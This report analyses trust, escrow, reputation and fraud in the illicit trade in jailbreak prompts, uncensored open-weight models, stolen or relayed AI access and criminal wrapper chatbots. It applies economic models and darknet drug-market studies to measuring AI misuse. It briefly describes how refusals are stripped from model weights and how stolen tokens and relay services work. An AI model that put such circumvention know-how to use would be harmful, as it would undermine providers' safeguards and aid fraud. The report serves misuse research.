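# Trust between buyers and sellers in the illicit trade in jailbreaks, uncensored models and stolen AI access

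## What is sold, where, and why buyers need a reason to trust sellers

The illicit trade in artificial intelligence (AI) is the selling and sharing of ways to use AI models that the companies behind them have tried to prevent. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code on request. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for malicious software or help with fraud. The companies that run commercial models, called providers here, also decide who may open an account, in which countries and on what terms. People can often get round these restrictions for free, but some pay a stranger, who usually trades under a pseudonym and may be lying about the goods.

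The problem of trusting anonymous sellers arose earlier in the markets for drugs and stolen card numbers. Those markets developed a *trust infrastructure* of ratings, escrow, deposits, arbitration and warranties that lets anonymous traders deal with each other. How far it carries over to AI goods affects how well adverts and sales can be used to estimate AI misuse. If buyers can rely on sellers, adverts and sales are a rough guide to how many people obtain a forbidden capability, but if most sellers cheat, the adverts are weak evidence of how many do.

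### The three goods

A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Because it is only text, the seller can send it in a message and keep selling it, the buyer can pass it on, and nobody can take it back. It can lose its value overnight if the provider retrains the model or adds a filter so that the prompt no longer works.

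An *uncensored model* is a file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses "uncensoring" for techniques that deliberately remove the refusals trained into those weights, as distinct from getting past an external filter. One method is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is "abliteration", which *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) describes as deleting the model's refusal direction, the internal pattern associated with refusing, from its weights. Fafuła's edited models behaved differently even on a task that provoked no refusals, so the buyer gets a somewhat different model, not just the original without its refusals. Neither the seller nor the original developer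 can switch off a copy on the buyer's own disk.

With *stolen access*, the model stays on the provider's computers and the buyer gets only a way to use it. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a login normally works. When the user signs in, the service issues a session cookie or access token, a piece of data that accompanies every later request. The service uses the token to identify the account, checks its permissions and remaining quota, runs the model and records the usage against that account. An API key does the same job for software that calls the model directly. Anyone who holds another person's password, token or key can therefore use up that person's quota until the owner changes the credential or the provider suspends the account.

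Some sellers pool access instead of selling individual accounts. A *relay service*, also called a transfer station or shadow API, forwards customers' requests to a commercial model through accounts that the reseller controls. The reseller may have stolen those accounts, opened them in bulk to collect free allowances, or paid for them and shared them against the provider's terms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to high prices and to providers' refusal to serve some regions, and says that the people who can't afford official prices include researchers and students. A customer of a relay service has broken a provider's rules, perhaps unknowingly, but may only want help with something harmless, such as a thesis.

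Many buyers get these goods indirectly, by subscribing to a *wrapper service*, a paid chatbot that passes requests to a model made by someone else. The model that answers is the *backend model*, and buyers often do not know which one it is. The operator can add a hidden jailbreak to each customer's message, host an uncensored model, or use a stolen key to avoid paying for access, and can combine these methods or change them from week to week. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of the market, gives the example of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator closed it in August 2023. Later sellers have reused the name for thin interfaces to models such as Grok and Mixtral. Operators can also practice *model substitution*, which means selling access to one model while answering with a cheaper one.

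### Where the trade takes place

A *cryptomarket* is a darknet shopping site where many vendors sell under one operator, usually with ratings and escrow. Buyers reach it through Tor, software that hides where they are connecting from, and pay in cryptocurrency. Later sites followed the model of Silk Road, which opened in 2011. *A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces*, a study of 41 such sites in 2021, found that operators mostly take between 3 and 6 per cent of each sale. They earn more when more people buy, so they have a reason to keep buyers confident.

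An *underground forum* is a discussion board where members also trade criminal goods and moderators may settle disputes. One such forum, Hack Forums, has over 5 million members, according to *Breaking the Ice* (Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024). Members may spend months talking about programming or games before they buy or sell anything, so buyers can often see a seller's history on the forum.

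Telegram and Discord channels offer buyers less protection. The seller may also run the channel, and can then delete complaints. Automated accounts, or bots, can take payment and deliver the product, and on Telegram the bot can itself be the chatbot the customer has paid for. The 2021 mapping study describes one drug market that sold through Telegram bots without escrow, though it kept a separate site for reviews and vendor profiles.

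Much of the supply of AI goods is on ordinary websites. People publish uncensored models on the same public repositories that researchers use for lawful ones, and 10a Labs describes a company that openly sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones, at listed prices. A buyer who can get what they want on these sites has little reason to visit a darknet market.

### One purchase, from advert to dispute

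In lawful trade, a cheated customer has remedies even against a stranger. Moeller (2023), in *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs*, a review of 13 studies, points out that buyers expect the authorities to prosecute fraud and expect to get their money back, for instance through the card company. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen account lacks these remedies. Complaining to the police would mean confessing, no card company can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, and the buyer does not know whom to sue. Criminals who deal face to face can at least threaten each other. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, which draws on interviews with almost 250 investigators, security professionals and former offenders, notes that anonymity online removes that option.

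Suppose a buyer finds a forum advert for a month's use of an "unrestricted" chatbot at $100. The seller's profile shows a joining date, past deals and a *rating* from earlier customers. The advert is followed by several *vouches*, public statements by members that the seller delivered. Some may come from what Hack Forums calls a vouch copy, a free product given to a trusted member in return for a review. On stricter forums, the vouching starts earlier. Lusthaus reports that a newcomer commonly needs two existing members as sponsors, and that a sponsor may have to compensate the victims if the newcomer cheats.

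The seller may also have left a *deposit* with the forum. Unlike a rating, a deposit is money that an arbitrator can award to someone else. The security researcher Jon DiMaggio told SecurityWeek that established criminals sometimes deposit bitcoin before any work begins, and that the forum can use it to pay a partner who wins a claim. Cryptomarkets charge new vendors a bond, mostly between $100 and $500, which some markets refund. A bond of that size deters a casual cheat, but a seller who expects to take several thousand dollars and vanish can accept losing it.

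Payment can go through *escrow*, in which a third party holds the $100 until the buyer confirms delivery. On forums the third party is often an administrator, who keeps 3 to 5 per cent as a fee. Cryptomarkets usually build escrow into the site and automatically release the money to the vendor if the buyer says nothing for a set period, such as 14 days. Some markets offer a version in which the buyer, vendor and operator each hold a key and any two must sign to move the money, so the operator cannot take it alone.

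Sellers can often avoid escrow. Cryptomarkets let their most trusted vendors "finalise early", which means they receive the money at once. One market in the 2021 study required these vendors to have 250 sales, $25,000 in turnover and 90 per cent positive feedback. Any vendor may be able to avoid escrow on digital goods, which include all AI goods, because some markets sell them through "autoshops" that take payment and deliver immediately.

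Suppose a buyer pays for a month of chatbot access through escrow, with the forum administrator holding the money. The login arrives within minutes and works, so the buyer confirms delivery and the administrator pays the seller. If the chatbot stops working on the ninth day, escrow no longer helps, because it covered only the delivery. The buyer must then rely on the *warranty*, the seller's promise to replace goods that fail within a stated time. Marjanov and colleagues observe that the law makes such guarantees binding in ordinary markets. On a forum, only the seller's reputation and any deposit they have made back the promise.

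When the seller ignores two messages, the buyer asks for arbitration. Both sides post their evidence, mostly chat logs, and an arbitrator decides. On Russian-speaking forums the arbitrator is often an independent specialist who works across several sites, and on English-language ones it is usually an administrator. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* describes three forums with dedicated arbitration rooms, one of which also has a "Black List" room for confirmed scams. The usual penalty is expulsion, which destroys the reputation attached to the seller's name. The buyer may not get any money back. Some forums may pay from the deposit, and some sellers may repay the buyer to protect future business, but administrators on Hack Forums punish the offending account and refund nothing. If the money were still in a cryptomarket's escrow, the market's staff could return it.

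Each device replaces trust in a stranger with trust in somebody else, who can also cheat. Sellers write their own reviews from second accounts. A seller or market operator can also run an *exit scam*, building up trust and then disappearing with the money.

Sellers may have made very little of what they sell. *Vendor specialisation*, in which sellers confine themselves to one product or one link of a supply chain, is normal in cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how the steps of a single crime became separate industries, with some groups breaking into computers and others renting out networks of infected machines. In AI goods, one person might steal API keys, a second pool them behind a relay, and a third set up and advertise a chatbot that uses the relay. Specialists who depend on each other trade repeatedly and soon learn whom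 to avoid. Retail customers don't have this experience, and when the product fails they can't tell which part of the chain was responsible.

### From offers to harm

Several different quantities separate the number of adverts from the level of danger, though writers on AI misuse often infer the second directly from the first. An invented example can help distinguish these quantities.

One seller advertises a single criminal chatbot on six forums, which makes six *offers*. Two hundred people pay for it, and they are the *buyers*. Fifty of them give up after the first day, while thirty others each share their login with two friends, which leaves 210 *users*. Fifty of the users each attempt fraud with the chatbot ten times in a year, and 7 per cent of the attempts work, so there are 35 *successful misuses*. The victims lose $2,000 each time, so the *harm* is $70,000.

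The last part of this sum follows a standard method of risk analysis. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. In the simplest case these multiply:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

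The formula does not include offers or buyers. They affect harm only through the number of actors, and they are only loosely related to that number because many buyers never attempt a crime and many users never bought anything. Murray and colleagues also compare each result with a baseline in which attackers make negligible use of AI. If the fifty fraudsters would have managed 25 frauds without the chatbot, the chatbot accounts for ten of the 35, or $20,000.

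The *reach of misuse* is the number of people who obtain a restricted AI capability and use it to do harm, not the number who are offered it. In the example, it is at most 35, because one person may have committed several of the frauds. Counting all 200 customers would overstate it.

No single kind of evidence covers offers, purchases, use and harm. Economic theory can predict which goods will attract cheats, but not how many people are involved. Collections of adverts and forum posts record offers, and Herley and Florêncio warned in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) against inferring large sums of money from them. Customer reviews on cryptomarkets give an approximate count of purchases. Seized or leaked databases can give a better one, and sometimes show who paid and what they asked a chatbot to do. Test purchases show whether an offer is genuine, but not how many other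 people accepted it. Honeypots, which are decoy services or credentials that researchers set out for thieves to find, record use and attempted misuse, but only by people who fall for them. Download counts for uncensored models don't show how many people use them, because one person or automated program can download many copies. Successful misuse and harm appear mainly in the records of victims, police, AI providers and security companies, and it is often unclear from these whether AI made a difference. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

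## What economic theory predicts for each kind of good

Economists have long studied markets in which the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. Their models show when honest sellers stay in such a market, when they leave, and when they would earn more by cheating. Most of this work is about used cars, inventions and ordinary consumer goods, so the prices in the AI examples here are invented.

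### How cheats drive out honest sellers

In a *lemons market*, buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so the bad ones drive out the good. The name comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose main example was used cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose that a month's access to a working unrestricted chatbot is worth $100 to a buyer and costs an honest seller $40 to supply. A fake is worth nothing and costs nothing. If 70 per cent of the offers are real, a buyer who cannot tell which ones they are will pay at most $70 for any of them. At that price an honest seller makes $30 and a cheat makes $70, so more cheats join. When only half the offers are real, the price can be no higher than $50 and the honest seller's profit shrinks to $10. Below 40 per cent, buyers will not pay even the $40 that a real service costs, and honest sellers leave. Honest sellers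 therefore stay only while

share of real offers × value to the buyer ≥ cost to the seller

Once the sellers of working services have gone, a buyer who understands the situation pays nothing. No working services are sold, although each sale would have left the buyer and seller a combined $60 better off. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes this lost trade as well as the money that cheats take.

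The market can also fail without outright fakes. In Akerlof's own version, the quality of cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at any price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them. The average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p* and no cars sell. AI services vary in quality in much the same way, since a chatbot may run on a leading model or on something slightly or much worse.

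Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name works because a disappointed customer can punish its owner by not buying again. Criminal chatbots have names too, but a seller cannot go to court to protect one. Since several unrelated sellers have traded as WormGPT, a customer who avoids the name may be punishing someone who never cheated them. Licences have a closer equivalent in underground forums that vet new members.

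### When a reputation is worth keeping

The lemons model treats each seller as either honest or a cheat, but a seller can also deliver one month and cheat the next. Economists call this temptation to cheat moral hazard. Forums that fail to control moral hazard risk becoming places where scammers scam each other, according to *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023).

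Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the hope of repeat business prevents cheating. They assumed that no court or other third party enforces promises, which fits an illicit market well. Buyers can punish a cheating seller only by no longer buying, so a seller stays honest if cheating once would gain less than the future profit it would lose.

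Take the same chatbot at its full price of $100. An honest seller makes $60 every month. Let *d* be the weight the seller gives to next month's trade, so that with *d* = 0.9 a dollar of profit next month counts as 90 cents today. The value of staying honest is

60 + 60*d* + 60*d*² + … = 60/(1 − *d*)

A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing makes $100 once and then loses all their customers. Honesty pays if 60/(1 − *d*) is at least 100, so *d* must be at least 0.4. A seller who expects to be arrested soon, or who needs cash this week, may have a lower *d*.

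The threshold is the seller's cost divided by the price. If competition pushes the price down to $50, *d* has to be at least 0.8, and at $40 an honest seller has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers may need to pay more than the competitive price to get honest service. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* adds that a high price reassures buyers only if they know what the product costs to make. Customers of a wrapper service who don't know the backend model can't tell whether a $100 subscription leaves the operator with $60 or $95.

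Klein and Leffler also assumed that every buyer hears about the cheating and that the cheat cannot return under a new name. Forums and cryptomarkets spread the news fairly well, but new names are easy to get. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied a game in which randomly matched strangers can cooperate or cheat. With permanent names, full cooperation is possible as long as no more than half the players leave in each round. If names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. They proved that if players sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one in which established players treat all newcomers badly for a while. The prospect of going through that treatment again discourages people from changing names.

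In the chatbot example, cheating brings in an extra $40 per customer this month, but next month the seller has to pay dues on a new name, either through a fresh deposit or by selling cheaply until buyers trust it. With *d* = 0.9, those dues must be at least $44 per customer to make cheating unprofitable. A $500 bond, the top of the usual range on cryptomarkets, would therefore deter only sellers with 11 or fewer customers. If new names are free, cheating is profitable however much the seller cares about the future.

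Established drug vendors seem to have a lot to lose. *Dealing with Uncertainty* studies the sudden disappearance of one of the two dominant darknet platforms, which forced its sellers to start again elsewhere without their ratings. Prices fell by up to 9 per cent on average and took about three months to recover. Sellers whom buyers could identify as good earned $1,650 more per week. If that gap lasted three months, losing a good reputation would cost about $21,000, or less if the gap narrowed as ratings recovered. That is enough to deter small thefts, but not an exit scam by a vendor holding more than that in customers' money.

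### How patches and bans weaken reputations

A drug vendor can expect to find customers for the same product next month. A seller of AI goods may have nothing to sell by then, because the provider has blocked the prompt or closed the accounts. Let *s* be the chance that the product still works next month. The seller receives next month's profit only if it does, so the condition for honesty becomes

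*d* × *s* ≥ 0.4

Friedman and Resnick note the same effect in their game, where a player's chance of staying for another round acts as a discount factor.

For a patient seller with *d* = 0.9, staying honest is worth $600 if the product is certain to survive, compared with $100 from cheating. If the product has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each month, *d* × *s* is 0.36 and honesty is worth only about $94, so the same seller, just as patient, does better by cheating. Cheating becomes the better choice when *s* falls below about 0.44. A provider that patches jailbreaks or bans accounts quickly enough can therefore turn reliable sellers into cheats, and the lemons problem may then drive away buyers whom the patches did not affect.

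A seller who hears that the provider will add a new filter next week has an *s* of zero and makes more by cheating today, however good their record. Cheating should therefore be more common around expected crackdowns.

This argument holds only if losing the product means losing the business. A relay service that controls hundreds of accounts can replace a banned one before customers notice. Suppose these replacements raise its monthly cost per customer from $40 to $58. The repeat-sale condition is then *d* ≥ 0.58, which a seller with *d* = 0.9 easily meets. Bans reduce this seller's profits but don't make it dishonest. They do more damage to the reputation of someone who sells single accounts, or who knows one good prompt and can't write another. How long jailbreaks last is an empirical question, but *s* should measure the survival of the seller's business, not of any one prompt or account.

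### What escrow can and cannot cover

Escrow solves the simplest problem, non-delivery, as long as the buyer can recognise a failure before the third party releases the money. A seller who sends nothing doesn't get the $100, so even a seller with no interest in future trade does better by delivering.

With AI goods, the failure often comes after the seller has the money, as with the subscription that stopped on its ninth day. The administrator could hold the payment for the full month, but that would move the risk to the seller. A customer could use the service for 29 days and then complain that it never worked, or get the account banned through careless requests. The arbitrator would have only the two parties' word and some screenshots. Paying in small instalments limits what either side can lose, but it suits a service better than a file or prompt, which the seller hands over all at once.

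Model substitution is harder to deal with because the customer may never notice it. Suppose that the promised model costs the seller $40 a month per customer and a weaker one costs $10. An honest seller makes $60 and a substituting seller makes $90. If customers have a chance *x* of finding out each month, and leave when they do, substitution is worth

90/(1 − *d* × *s* × (1 − *x*))

With *d* = 0.9 and a business that is sure to survive, this exceeds the honest seller's $600 only if customers find out less than about once in 18 months. An occasional check by a knowledgeable customer would keep the seller honest. But if bans reduce the chance of survival to 60 per cent a month, honesty is worth only about $130, and substitution pays unless customers have at least a 43 per cent chance of detecting it each month. Frequent bans thus encourage hidden cheating as well as open theft. Only audits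 can establish how often relay services substitute models.

Buyers have to rely more on the seller's record where escrow can't help, and there is some evidence from the drug trade that they do. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, analysed 10,465 exchanges on Silk Road 3.1, a darknet drug market. Good ratings raised prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription drugs, which buyers can recognise by their packaging and markings. A login to a well-known chatbot is like a prescription drug, since the buyer can see the provider's own page. A wrapper service with an unknown backend model is more like a non-prescription drug, so ratings should matter more for it. The wider evidence is mixed, however. Holtkamp and colleagues cite a review in which about 41 per cent of the studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or a negative one.

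Escrow also requires buyers to trust whoever holds the money. Bancroft, Squirrell and colleagues (2019), in *Producing trust among illicit actors*, spent five months in 2017 observing a darknet forum for psychedelic drugs that had no central escrow or vendor ratings. Members considered central escrow dangerous because it made them depend on operators whom the police might catch or replace. Instead, they judged each other by their contributions to discussions and dealt directly with vendors. The forum outlasted many better-equipped markets, but it depended on a shared culture and long membership. Enthusiasts who swap jailbreaks may have these, but someone who wants a fraud tool for one month probably does not.

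### Why access is easier to sell than a prompt

A buyer can't judge whether a jailbreak prompt is worth $100 without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they can copy it without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this paradox for information in general. Patents and other legal rights partly solve it for inventors, who can show an idea and still control its use, but sellers of jailbreaks have no such rights.

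The seller could show the prompt's results without revealing the prompt, for instance with a screenshot of a forbidden answer. But a screenshot is easy to fake, and even a genuine one shows only that the prompt worked once. Arrow observed that a buyer who can't inspect information may judge it by the average value of similar information bought in the past. In a market full of useless prompts that average is low, so the lemons problem returns.

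The first sale also puts the seller's monopoly at risk. As Arrow pointed out, any one buyer can end it, because copying information costs almost nothing. If finding a working prompt took $400 worth of effort, the seller needs four buyers at $100 each to recover that before one of them posts the prompt or undercuts the price. Escrow makes this worse, since a dishonest buyer can keep the text, claim that it failed and ask for a refund. However, the low cost of copying also means that a seller who already has a working prompt saves nothing by withholding it, so the sellers most tempted to cheat are those who never had one or whose prompt has just stopped working.

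Arrow argued that, without legal protection, owners of information can keep an effective monopoly on it only by using it themselves. Selling access comes close to this, because the operator of a wrapper service keeps the jailbreak hidden and sells only the answers. Customers can try the service for a day without getting the prompt, and they have to keep paying to use it. This repeat business gives the operator a reason to be honest. The protection is incomplete, because using information tends to reveal some of it. If the backend model is commercial, every request also sends the jailbreak to the provider that wants to block it.

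A model file has only part of this problem. Its owner can let a buyer test the model remotely before handing over the weights, and no provider can later disable the copy. But after one sale the buyer can redistribute the file and has no reason to return, so the owner has more to gain from renting out the model than from selling it.

### Openly advertised markets as lemons markets

In 2009, Herley and Florêncio applied the lemons model to the public chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins. They first asked why anyone would sell a card number for 50 cents if it could yield $2,000. Even a thief who couldn't use the card should have been able to find a partner who would take a smaller share of the proceeds.

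They answered that most of the sellers were probably "rippers", who take payment and deliver nothing. The channels met every condition for a lemons market. Buyers could not verify the balance on a card or know how many other people had bought it. Changing the password on a stolen bank account would alert its owner, so even a buyer who checked the balance could not secure sole use of the money. Sellers could change names when someone exposed them, and buyers could not reverse payments. In one channel that other researchers had monitored, 22 per cent of the posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic test that all genuine numbers pass.

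Herley and Florêncio described rippers as a tax on every purchase. In their example, victims of card fraud lost a median of $350, so if banks stop 90 per cent of fraud, a genuine card number is worth $35 to a criminal. Suppose it sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money to justify the risk. They must then get an average of $7 from each number, so one in five must be genuine. For every 1,000 numbers sold, honest sellers receive $700 and rippers $2,800.

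The 80 per cent in this example is illustrative, since none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had recorded a completed sale. It also depends heavily on the share of fraud that banks are assumed to stop. If banks stopped 98 per cent of fraud, a genuine number would be worth $7, and buyers paying $3.50 would double their money if there were no rippers. A low price may therefore mean that sellers cheat, or just that the goods are hard to turn into cash.

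The argument about measurement does not depend on the 80 per cent figure. The security company Symantec had counted card offers worth $163 million at the sellers' asking prices, and put their potential value at $5.3 billion by assuming that each card would yield the full $350. Herley and Florêncio objected that an offer is not a sale, and that the sellers who ask the most and sell the least raise the average most. Assuming that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, they arrived at $82 million, which they still considered too high. They expected the profitable trade to happen out of sight, among gangs and regular partners who had stopped dealing with strangers, leaving the open channels to newcomers, people with goods they could not use themselves, and rippers.

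The most direct reply is *Then and Now*, in which Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared two forums. Their data on Carders.de, a German forum whose database leaked in 2010, supported the lemons view. Banned members had higher reputation scores than ordinary members, and traders approached known rippers as often as they approached other members. Yet of 50 private conversations that the researchers sampled on the forum, 43 began a trade and 27 ended in an agreement, although an agreement does not prove that anyone delivered.

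The other forum was a Russian-language market for hacking tools, which admitted newcomers only after checking their profiles on other forums. Reputation scores generally rose with a member's rank, and administrators held trials in which both sides produced evidence. One trial about a $2,800 dispute lasted 29 days and ended with the seller's expulsion. Allodi and colleagues concluded that criminals had learned how to run a working market. They had weaker evidence for the Russian forum than for the German one, because they could not read its private messages and knew of individual deals mainly from disputes. The evidence still shows that a market with effective rules can survive bad faith among criminals.

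Thomas, Huang and colleagues go further and describe internet crime as increasingly dependent on specialists who sell each other services. They disagree with Herley and Florêncio, who expected successful criminals to keep the work within their own groups. If Thomas and his co-authors are right, closing down one supplier can disrupt many crimes at once. However, neither they nor Allodi's team justify adding up adverts, because an advert looks much the same in a vetted forum with trials as in an open channel, even though the two are very different.

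AI goods differ from stolen cards in ways that weaken the argument that a low price suggests a scam. A buyer can use a chatbot directly, without the difficult step of getting money out of a bank. A seller can keep using a jailbreak after selling it to many customers, whereas a stolen card has only one balance to drain. Stolen model access is most like a stolen card, because buyers who share a login compete for its quota and make a ban more likely. But a thief with $10,000 of someone else's quota may sensibly sell it for very little if he has no use for it before the owner notices. A steep discount on stolen access is therefore weaker evidence of a scam than a 50-cent card number was.

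### Predictions for the four goods

The predictions in the table are the author's own, derived from these models rather than taken from any source. The prices in the examples are invented, so the models can be used to compare the goods but not to estimate rates of cheating. The last column lists observations that would count against each prediction.

| Good | What the buyer can check before escrow pays out | What can go wrong later | Prediction | Evidence against it |
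|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Whether the prompt works today, but only after receiving the text | The provider blocks it, or buyers copy and share it | Low prices, few lasting sellers and much free sharing; successful sellers switch to selling access | Sellers who keep charging high prices for plain text over long periods |
| Uncensored model files | Whether the model runs and complies, but not hidden malicious code or every loss of quality | Little, since nobody can disable the copy | Escrow works well, but few people pay because free copies circulate; sellers charge for hosting instead | A large paid trade in files that are also available for free |
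| Wrapper services | Whether the chatbot answers, but not which model does | The operator switches to a cheaper model, loses the backend or disappears | Most of the paid trade; ratings matter most here, and hidden substitution outlasts simple non-delivery | Customers who reliably get the promised model from sellers with no reputation to lose |
| Stolen access | Whether the login works and how much quota remains at that moment | The owner or provider cuts it off, or the seller resells it to others | Cheap single accounts with short warranties; relay services keep customers longer but have more scope for substitution | Single accounts that sell at close to official prices, or relays that fail as often as single accounts |

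## Sales records from darknet drug markets

Cryptomarkets publish much of the sales information that a lawful shop would keep private. A drug listing shows the price, weight, payment terms and dated buyer ratings. Researchers copy these pages with automated programs and treat each rating as evidence of a sale. They miss unrated sales and can't tell real purchases from staged ones. The records still let them test whether buyers prefer escrow and pay more to sellers with good reputations, as economic theory predicts.

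### Escrow and sales on AlphaBay

The largest of these studies, *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023), examined escrow using 466,714 sales by 2,566 sellers on AlphaBay, a very large market that police later closed. The sales took place between March 2015 and January 2017 and covered eight kinds of drug. Sellers set the terms of payment for each listing. About 80 per cent of listings used escrow and the rest required payment in advance. Buyers could not change the terms, but they could choose a different listing, sometimes from the same seller.

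Sellers have good reasons to avoid escrow. It makes them wait longer for their money, and the bitcoin may lose value in the meantime. The police may seize the funds, the market's operators may steal them, or a dishonest buyer may refuse to release the payment. A seller whose customers will come back anyway can drop escrow without losing them. Andrei and colleagues found that sellers with more repeat customers were slightly less likely to offer it. The probability of offering escrow was one percentage point lower with an extra 305 sales to repeat customers, or with an extra 100 days of trading. The number of good reviews made no clear difference. Nearly three quarters of the variation in whether escrow was offered was between sellers, which suggests that most had a settled policy.

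This pattern makes it misleading to simply compare listings with and without escrow. An established vendor who demands payment in advance might sell 50 units from a listing while a newcomer who offers escrow sells five, only because the established vendor already had customers. Andrei and colleagues therefore used fixed-effects models, which compare listings from the same seller. They also adjusted for the month, the drug, its price, weight and origin, and the seller's reviews and repeat customers up to that point. Listings with escrow sold 5.4 fewer items each, against an average of about 15. The model's coefficient, which is on a logarithmic scale, implies a smaller drop of a little over a fifth.

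Fixed effects control for whatever stays the same about a seller, but not for the seller's reasons for treating two listings differently. A vendor might demand advance payment for a bestseller and offer escrow to persuade people to try something new. Slow sales would then be the reason for the escrow rather than its result. The estimate also rests on sellers who used both methods, because those who always used one offer no comparison. And because it measures sales per listing, if escrow wins a customer who later buys from the same vendor's advance-payment listings, those later sales count toward advance payment.

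Andrei and colleagues suggest that escrow may crowd out trust between traders. They also considered whether buyers avoided escrow listings because they cost more. Escrow listings cost $1.08 more per gram on average, but the gap fell to $0.34 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared similar listings. Adjusting for price also left the drop in sales almost unchanged. Higher prices therefore probably explain little of the drop, although the researchers note that some of their other results fit that explanation. In support of crowding out, they found that buyers wrote warmer comments after paying in advance and used words such as "trust" slightly more often. But people who pay in advance have often already decided that a seller is reliable, so their comments might be warmer even if escrow doesn't reduce trust.

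For purchases above about $1,100, the result reversed and escrow was associated with higher sales, except for heroin and for drugs sent from Australia or the United Kingdom. This fits the theory of repeat business, because an AlphaBay vendor who cheated risked losing their reputation and a $300 deposit, and one large order could be worth more than both. Large orders were a small share of transactions but brought in 44 per cent of the market's revenue, so escrow may have mattered more to total revenue than to the typical buyer.

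### What a good rating is worth

Several studies have found that sellers benefit from a good reputation. NSCR, a Dutch institute for research on crime, summarises work from 2017 by Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, who found that sellers with better ratings asked higher prices and sold faster. Part of the benefit may come from being easier to find, since Tech4Humanity Lab's *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus* links high ratings on that market to greater visibility as well as higher prices. Other studies have found no effect on price.

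Holtkamp and colleagues tested whether the disagreement arises because reputation matters only for risky goods. Their data cover 10,465 exchanges on Silk Road 3.1 among 4,891 people or accounts, 82 of them vendors. The data begin in January 2017, just after the operators had wiped every account and rating, and end in February 2018, so all the vendors had to build a reputation from nothing. The researchers measured reputation by the share of a vendor's ratings that had five stars and by the tone of the written comments, which they scored by counting favourable and unfavourable words.

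Neither star ratings nor written comments predicted prices across the market as a whole. An effect appeared only when prescription drugs, whose quality is easier to check, were analysed separately from the rest. Each extra ten percentage points of five-star ratings raised the price of non-prescription drugs by about 7 per cent relative to prescription drugs. From a vendor ten points below the average rating, a non-prescription purchase cost about $108 and a prescription one about $177. Written comments had a similar effect. Non-prescription purchases were $82 cheaper than prescription ones when a vendor's comments were well below average, and $22 more expensive when the comments were the most favourable in the data.

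Holtkamp and colleagues ranked drugs by how strictly United Nations treaties control them, and expected buyers to pay more for a trusted vendor when the legal penalties were harsher. They found no consistent pattern, either in the whole market or among 551 sales within the United States. They attribute this to people responding more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

The quality result is plausible but rests on less evidence than 10,465 sales might suggest. Only about a tenth of the sales were of prescription drugs, and all the differences in reputation came from 82 vendors. The outcome measured was the total a buyer spent on a purchase, so some of the effect could still reflect larger orders from trusted vendors, even though the researchers adjusted for weight.

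### Buyers return to sellers they know

A buyer who has already dealt with a seller has better information than any rating provides. Researchers can rarely study how this experience affects later purchases, because most markets hide buyers' names. Abraxas, a smaller market that operated in 2015, gave each buyer a distinct identifier in the code of its pages. Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten, in *Believe it when you see it*, used these identifiers to follow 2,614 buyers through 6,441 purchases. For each purchase, they listed every seller who was offering a similar quantity of the same drug at the time, 28 on average, and estimated what made the buyer choose one of them.

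Other people's ratings mattered most on the first purchase. A newcomer's odds of choosing a seller with 100 good ratings were more than twice the odds of choosing one with ten. On later purchases, the same difference raised the odds by only about half, whereas one good purchase from a seller multiplied the odds of choosing that seller again by about eleven. These figures are converted from the published odds ratios, which are 1.47 for ratings on a first purchase, and 1.2 for ratings and 33.5 for the buyer's own experience on later ones. The published ratios apply to the logarithms of the counts, and the conversions assume that the researchers added one to each count before taking its logarithm, as is usual when many counts are zero.

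Returning buyers made just over half of their purchases from someone they had used before, although they had plenty of alternatives. A quarter of these repeat purchases were for a different type of drug, so buyers seem to have trusted the seller and not just liked the product. Norbutas and colleagues also found that buyers kept returning to sellers with as many as 25 poor ratings from other people. On Silk Road 3.1, 57 per cent of sales were between a buyer and vendor who had dealt before. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* describes how vendors encourage repeat trade with loyalty programmes and free extras for regular customers.

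Fewer than 1 per cent of returning buyers' purchases on Abraxas were from a seller to whom they had previously given less than five stars. Many disappointed buyers stopped buying on Abraxas instead of looking for a better seller there. At any point, a disappointed buyer was about a third more likely than other buyers to stop. One cheat can therefore drive customers away from honest vendors, as the lemons model predicts, even on a market where nearly everyone seems satisfied.

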